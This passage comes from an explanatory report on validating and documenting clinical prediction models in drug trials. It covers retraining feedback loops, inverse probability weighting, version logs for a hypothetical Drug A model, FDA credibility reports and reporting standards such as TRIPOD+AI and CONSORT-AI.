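Retraining could then do serious harm. In the simplified model based on liver enzymes, 500 participants have raised enzymes and a 17% risk, so 85 would react without the preventive medicine, but only 5 do with it. A model retrained on these records would estimate their risk at 1%. If staff then stopped giving the medicine and sent these participants home, about 85 would react at home. Fosset and colleagues describe the same failure in sepsis, where early treatment prompted by a model makes high-risk patients appear low-risk in the data used to train the next version.

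The sponsor can reduce this danger by recording what staff did after every prediction and stating whether the model is meant to predict risk with or without the medicine. Records from before staff began using the model show the untreated risk directly, as long as the dose and the participants haven't changed. If nobody yet knows whether the medicine works, the sponsor can also randomise high-risk participants to receive it or not. This would measure the medicine's effect and keep an untreated group for testing the model.

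Inverse probability weighting is another partial solution. Suppose staff didn't give the medicine to 47 of the 470 participants rated high-risk, and 9 of the 47 reacted. If every high-risk participant had the same one-in-ten chance of going untreated, each untreated person can represent ten participants. The method then estimates that 90 of the 470 would have reacted without the medicine, the same number as in the original test. In practice the chance varies, and analysts estimate it from each person's records. The method fails if staff skipped the medicine for people who looked healthy in ways that nobody recorded, and it can't be used if everyone received the medicine. An estimate based on 9 reactions is also very imprecise.

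### Recording revisions and failures

A revised model's final result is hard to interpret without the earlier results. A log of these results for Drug A might look like this.

| Version | Change | Test data | Reactors missed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | – | Earlier trial, 100 reactors | 10 | Failed |
| 1.1 | Intercept shifted by 0.83 | The same participants | At most 2 | Not a valid test |
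| 2.0 | Kidney function added, weights refitted | New participants, 200 reactors | 6 | Failed |
| 2.1 | Late laboratory value removed | More new participants, 200 reactors | 3 | Passed |

The log lists three valid tests, but someone who saw only the last row would think the model had passed on its first. If all three versions were inadequate and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false success would have been 14%. Three misses would also meet the stricter limit for a sponsor that had planned five attempts, so the result in this case is fairly robust.

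For each version of the model, the sponsor should keep the parameters, the code that prepares the inputs, the cut-off, the data used for training and testing, and the dates of use at each site. For a language model, the sponsor should also keep the prompt, the settings and the supplier's exact version name. If the supplier can change the model without changing its name, the sponsor should regularly rerun a fixed set of cases to detect changes.

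Under the FDA's draft, the sponsor describes the results in a credibility assessment report. The sponsor and the agency discuss whether the sponsor should include this report in a submission or meeting package, or keep it until the FDA asks for it, for example during an inspection. If the sponsor keeps the report, the FDA might not learn of a failed version for years. For a high-risk model like Drug A's, the sponsor should offer the full log before the trial starts.

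Separate standards cover what researchers publish. Fosset and colleagues summarise their requirements:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024), for studies that develop or validate a prediction model, covers the data, their preparation, the performance measures and calibration.
- SPIRIT-AI (2020), for the protocols of trials that test an AI intervention, covers the model's version, how it may be updated, human oversight and data handling.
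- CONSORT-AI (2020), for the reports of those trials, covers how staff used the model, missing data and any updates.

A drug trial that uses a model only to score its endpoint isn't a trial of an AI intervention, so its sponsor might conclude that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI don't apply. But the standards' items on model versions and updates would be just as useful to readers of that trial. The two standards also leave out continuously learning systems because their developers considered such systems too early in development, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. So a sponsor could follow both and still have no instructions for reporting a model that changes every week.

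Researchers often omit information that these standards require. For example, few of the studies in the review of kidney disease models assessed calibration, though some may predate TRIPOD+AI. Regulatory clearance doesn't guarantee better evidence. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a study of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, more than 40% of which lacked clinical validation data. Following a reporting standard doesn't make a model valid, since a sponsor can fully report an inadequate test. But a reader who learns from the report that version 2.1 followed two failures can ask for another test.
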